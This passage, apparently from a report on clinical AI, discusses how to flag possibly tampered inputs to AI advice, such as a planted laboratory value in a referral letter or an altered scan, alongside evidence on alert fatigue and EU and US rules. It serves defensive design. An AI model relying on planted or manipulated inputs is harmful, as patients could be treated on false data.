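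Neither method can distinguish an attack from a poor scan or a rare disease. A flag based on either method should therefore report only the disagreement or the long list, and tampering should be investigated by checking the file.

### One more alert on the screen

Any new flag will add to the many warnings that hospital software already produces. Clinicians who get too many start to dismiss them without reading them, a problem known as *alert fatigue*. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction warnings, with a median of 87%. One large academic hospital averaged 48 alerts per admission, and a later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew and redesigned the system, which cut the number of alerts by 75%.

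Clinicians are sometimes right to override an alert. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that the message may be a duplicate, or that the clinician may know of an exception. In a hospital where 92% of alerts are insignificant, a doctor who judged every alert correctly would override most of them. The danger, described in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, is that overriding becomes automatic and clinicians also miss the alerts that could prevent harm.

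The number of alerts probably contributes to this. In a study of UK hospitals cited by *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who got fewer than ten. This evidence is only suggestive, because the nurses described their own vigilance at one point in time and busier wards may differ in other ways. The noise test's nine false flags a day in a department reading 300 scans look modest by comparison, but they would add to the alerts staff already get.

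A narrowly targeted alert can do much better. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined a warning about certain painkillers for patients with gene variants that slow the drugs' breakdown. Clinicians accepted it 1,479 of 2,361 times (63%). The yearly acceptance rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024, with no sign that they were tiring of it.

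The study's counts imply that clinicians accepted 96% of the alerts for patients who had not taken such drugs before, but only 40% for patients who had. Much of this gap may arise because a doctor whose patient has already taken a painkiller without trouble has evidence against the warning. The study had no comparison group with a vaguer alert, so it cannot show how much giving a specific reason helped.

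A warning also has to appear at the right time and reach someone who can act on it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert about unverified medicines that appeared when physicians opened a form before the pharmacist had finished with it. Another alert, about suicide risk, offered the nurse no action to take. A flag about a tampered scan would fail in similar ways if it reached the radiologist after the report had gone out, or reached someone with no access to the original file.

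The traffic light avoids the common irritation of unrequested alerts, because it appears only when a physician opens ChatGPT's advice. But it appears every time they do, and it will usually be orange if the raters seldom give 100%. A session of six cases cannot show whether physicians would still look at the light after a thousand cases.

### What the flag should state

A usable flag states what triggered it, how often such flags are right, and what to do next. For a planted laboratory result, it might read as follows (the numbers are invented):

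> Check the potassium result before using this advice. The AI relied on a value of 6.9 from the referral letter, but the laboratory's system shows 4.1 for the same sample. Of the last 40 flags like this one, 28 were due to errors in the letter. None was deliberate. Use the laboratory's value and run the AI again. If nobody can explain the difference, call the security desk.

The action comes first in the warning because a busy doctor may read no further. The reason given has to be the comparison that actually triggered the flag, which the doctor can check by opening two documents. The warning doesn't mention an attack because a typing error would produce the same mismatch.

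The third line is the hardest to supply. The rate of attacks is unknown, so a hospital can only count how earlier flags turned out, and only if someone records each outcome. Zero attacks in 40 flags is still compatible with a true share of about 7%, so the display should show the number of flags as well as the result. Some doctors will ignore a flag if they are told it is right only one time in ten, but they would probably learn the rate from experience anyway, and then trust the other flags less too.

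Qazi and colleagues' display gave ChatGPT's accuracy, but a physician deciding how to respond to a red light needs to know how often red lights are right. The registration also doesn't describe giving a reason for the low rating or suggesting a next step. Each rater could provide a short reason, but developers would have to test whether those reasons were correct before showing them to physicians.

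Some flags also justify more interruption than others. If a scan fails its signature check, the system could withhold the AI's result until someone has compared the files, while a disagreement between models could appear beside the answer without interrupting the doctor. Hospitals have tried similar tiered alerts for prescriptions, though the evidence comes from single sites.

### What regulators require

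European and American rules call for some of this information, though neither prescribes a particular flag. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be clear enough for users to interpret their output, with instructions that cover accuracy and known risks. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and security, including measures against inputs altered to cause errors. These articles do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reports that an amendment postponing the high-risk rules took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline now gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law, which include medical devices, and 2 December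 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses. In the United States, the current guidance is the FDA's non-binding *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), which explains which software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One criterion is whether clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation. To make that possible, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the software's inputs, validation and known limitations, along with any missing or unusual inputs for the patient, according to the CITI Program's summary. Software for urgent decisions generally fails this test, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images.
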